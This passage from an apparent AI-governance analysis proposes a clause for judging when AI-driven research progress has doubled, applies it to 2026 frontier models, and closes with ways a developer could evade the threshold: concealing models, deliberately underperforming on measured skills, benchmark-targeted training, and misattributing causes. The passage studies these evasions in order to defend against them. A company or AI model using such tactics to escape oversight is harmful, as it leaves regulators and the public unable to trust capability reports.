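| Anthropic's models or all developers' | 1.9x or 1.4x | 5 months (converted) |
| Clean period closed in October 2024 or February 2025 | About 2x or 1.6x | 5 months (converted) |
| METR or Anthropic as judge | July models plausibly crossed it, or the company crossed it in November | 4 months (actual dates) |
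| AI as a plausible cause, or AI alone doubling progress | 2x or 1.7x | 2 months (converted) |
| All models or released ones only | 1.9x or 1.7x | 2 months (converted) |

The baseline period has the largest effect on the date. The breakpoint has less effect but is easier to choose after seeing the scores. The page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* shows that with the third breakpoint Anthropic tried for Mythos Preview, at Claude Sonnet 4.5, the slope rose from 14.8 to 29.6 points a year, a ratio of 2.00. Moving the breakpoint one model later, to Opus 4.5, lowers the ratio to 1.86.

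The choice of metric doesn't fit into the table because changing the metric can turn a crossing into no crossing. Counting generations by name gives anything from 0.3x to 8.8x for OpenAI, depending on which names count as new generations. Probably nobody would defend either extreme, but sensible people could defend any of the baselines.

### Published proposals for rules and judges

METR's definition for its 2025 forecasting survey has most of what a rule needs, but it lacks a test of what caused the acceleration. The LessWrong proposal to halt at a two-month time horizon doesn't need that test, because its threshold is a level rather than a rate of progress.

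Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy partly provides for an outside judge. It sets rules for selecting external reviewers, for their timing and access, and for the contents of their reviews. These rules are part of Anthropic's risk report system, so the reviewers comment on a judgement the company has already made.

METR (2025) planned to regularly assess the risk from each company as a whole, instead of from one model at a time, and to combine the results into public assessments of the industry. Chan and Huamani report that METR relies on donations. It has relevant experience from pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but each company still decides whether to give it access.

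Governments could require access. Chan and colleagues propose confidential reporting, and the best candidates for it include how companies divide their compute and how much of their research spending goes to compute. These figures could be combined into industry-wide totals, which would protect trade secrets but couldn't show whether one company had crossed its own threshold.

### A model clause

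The following clause would suit a company in Anthropic's position. It would replace only the speed test, and the company would keep its separate test of whether models can do its researchers' jobs.

1. Progress means points gained on a named capability index. For each verdict, the judge refits the whole index, including the baseline period. New benchmarks enter under a published rule, and at least a quarter of the benchmarks must be ones that the judge holds and the company has not seen.
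2. The data include every model that most research staff can use, released or not, dated by the day they got access. The same rule applies to the baseline period.
3. The baseline is the fastest rate over any three successive frontier steps between July 1, 2023 and December 31, 2024.
4. Nobody chooses a breakpoint. The present rate is the slope through the latest four frontier models, or through more if four span less than six months.
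5. When the judge leaves out the largest single step and the time it took, the remaining steps must still average at least 1.25 times the baseline rate.
6. The speed test is met when the judge puts the chance that the present rate is at least double the baseline at one in three or higher.
7. The cause test is met unless the company shows that AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, averaging the results of counting AI first and counting it last.
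8. The judge is an outside body that takes no money from the company and has standing access to the data. It publishes the multiplier, the chance of a doubling and AI's share within 30 days of each new frontier model. The company may redact the judge's reasons but not these three numbers.
9. Changes to the clause take effect six months after the company announces them.

The baseline period ends at the close of 2024 because ending it too early is safer than ending it too late. The threshold is meant as a warning, so it requires only a one-in-three chance of a doubling. A company that waited until a doubling was more likely than not would miss many real ones.

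### The clause applied to 2026

In April, the latest four frontier models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which span just over six months. Anthropic reported their slope, with the break at Sonnet 4.5, as 2.00 times the earlier rate. They would probably have met the speed test in item 6, but most of the excess came from Mythos Preview. The other three were close to the old trend, so item 5 would have prevented a crossing. The cause test would probably have failed too, because in Anthropic's interviews, the credit went to human researchers.

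Claude Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September would not have changed the verdict, because progress after the jump stayed close to the old pace.

October is much closer, because the internal models now count. The window of about six months mostly excludes the Mythos Preview jump, so METR's 1.9x, which covers a whole year, is probably too high for this test. The alternative fit by dprkay, which treats the jump separately, gives a slope 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the faster slope starts ten weeks after staff first got Mythos Preview.

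The clause's baseline would be 11.6 points a year on the public scores, slightly below the pace in METR's baseline period. If the same proportion holds on Anthropic's index, the 1.63x becomes about 1.8x and METR's 1.9x becomes about 2x. Given METR's margin of error, the chance of a doubling is about 20% with the 1.8x figure and a little over half with the 2x figure.

The most likely verdict for October is therefore "not yet", although a judge with the latest scores could reasonably have found otherwise. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached double. If so, one or two more models would be enough to cross the threshold. The cause test would be met if METR's guess of 80% is roughly right.

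This warning is later than the one Anthropic gave on November 10, when it also relied on a forecast. But the clause would have made the reasons clearer, because readers would have known since April how close the company was, and which number had changed.

### What the clause costs, and how to game it

The clause excludes forecasts, so it can't trigger precautions until a speed-up shows in the scores. A company could keep "observe or expect" as a ground for extra precautions and use the clause only to decide when those precautions become compulsory.

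Protecting against one-off jumps also means missing some real doublings. In the earlier example, with a new model every two months, four models would pass item 5 only 63% of the time after a real doubling, because much of the gain often falls in one step by chance. A one-off jump as large as Mythos Preview's would still pass about a third of the time. The company could require a fifth model, but it would have to wait two more months.

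Like any fixed baseline, this one will become outdated, and every verdict will depend on the cause test. The company would then need a new baseline, and the six months' notice would stop it from changing the old one just before a crossing. But the notice would also delay a correction if the index turned out to have a serious flaw.

A company could still avoid the threshold in several ways. It could give its best model to fifty senior researchers and keep it from everyone else, so that the model never entered the data. It could decline to train on skills that the index measures, or retest its old models with better software. If retesting added 2 points to the score of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the last model in the baseline, the baseline would rise from 11.6 to 13.2 points a year and a multiplier of 2 would fall to less than 1.8. The judge would have to hold constant both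 the old models' scores and the software used to test them.

A company that wanted to cross the threshold early, perhaps to impress investors, could train towards the benchmarks it knows. The hidden quarter of the benchmarks would limit this and help the judge detect it, since scores on the known benchmarks would rise faster than scores on the hidden ones.

The cause test is the easiest part to manipulate, because it relies on the company's account of its own research. Item 7 puts the burden of proof on the company, so vague records count towards a crossing. But a company could hire heavily or buy more chips during a speed-up, then argue that the extra staff or chips caused most of the speed-up. To check that claim, the judge would need records of staffing, compute and AI use from before the speed-up began, which is a good reason to start collecting them while the multiplier is still close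 to 1.
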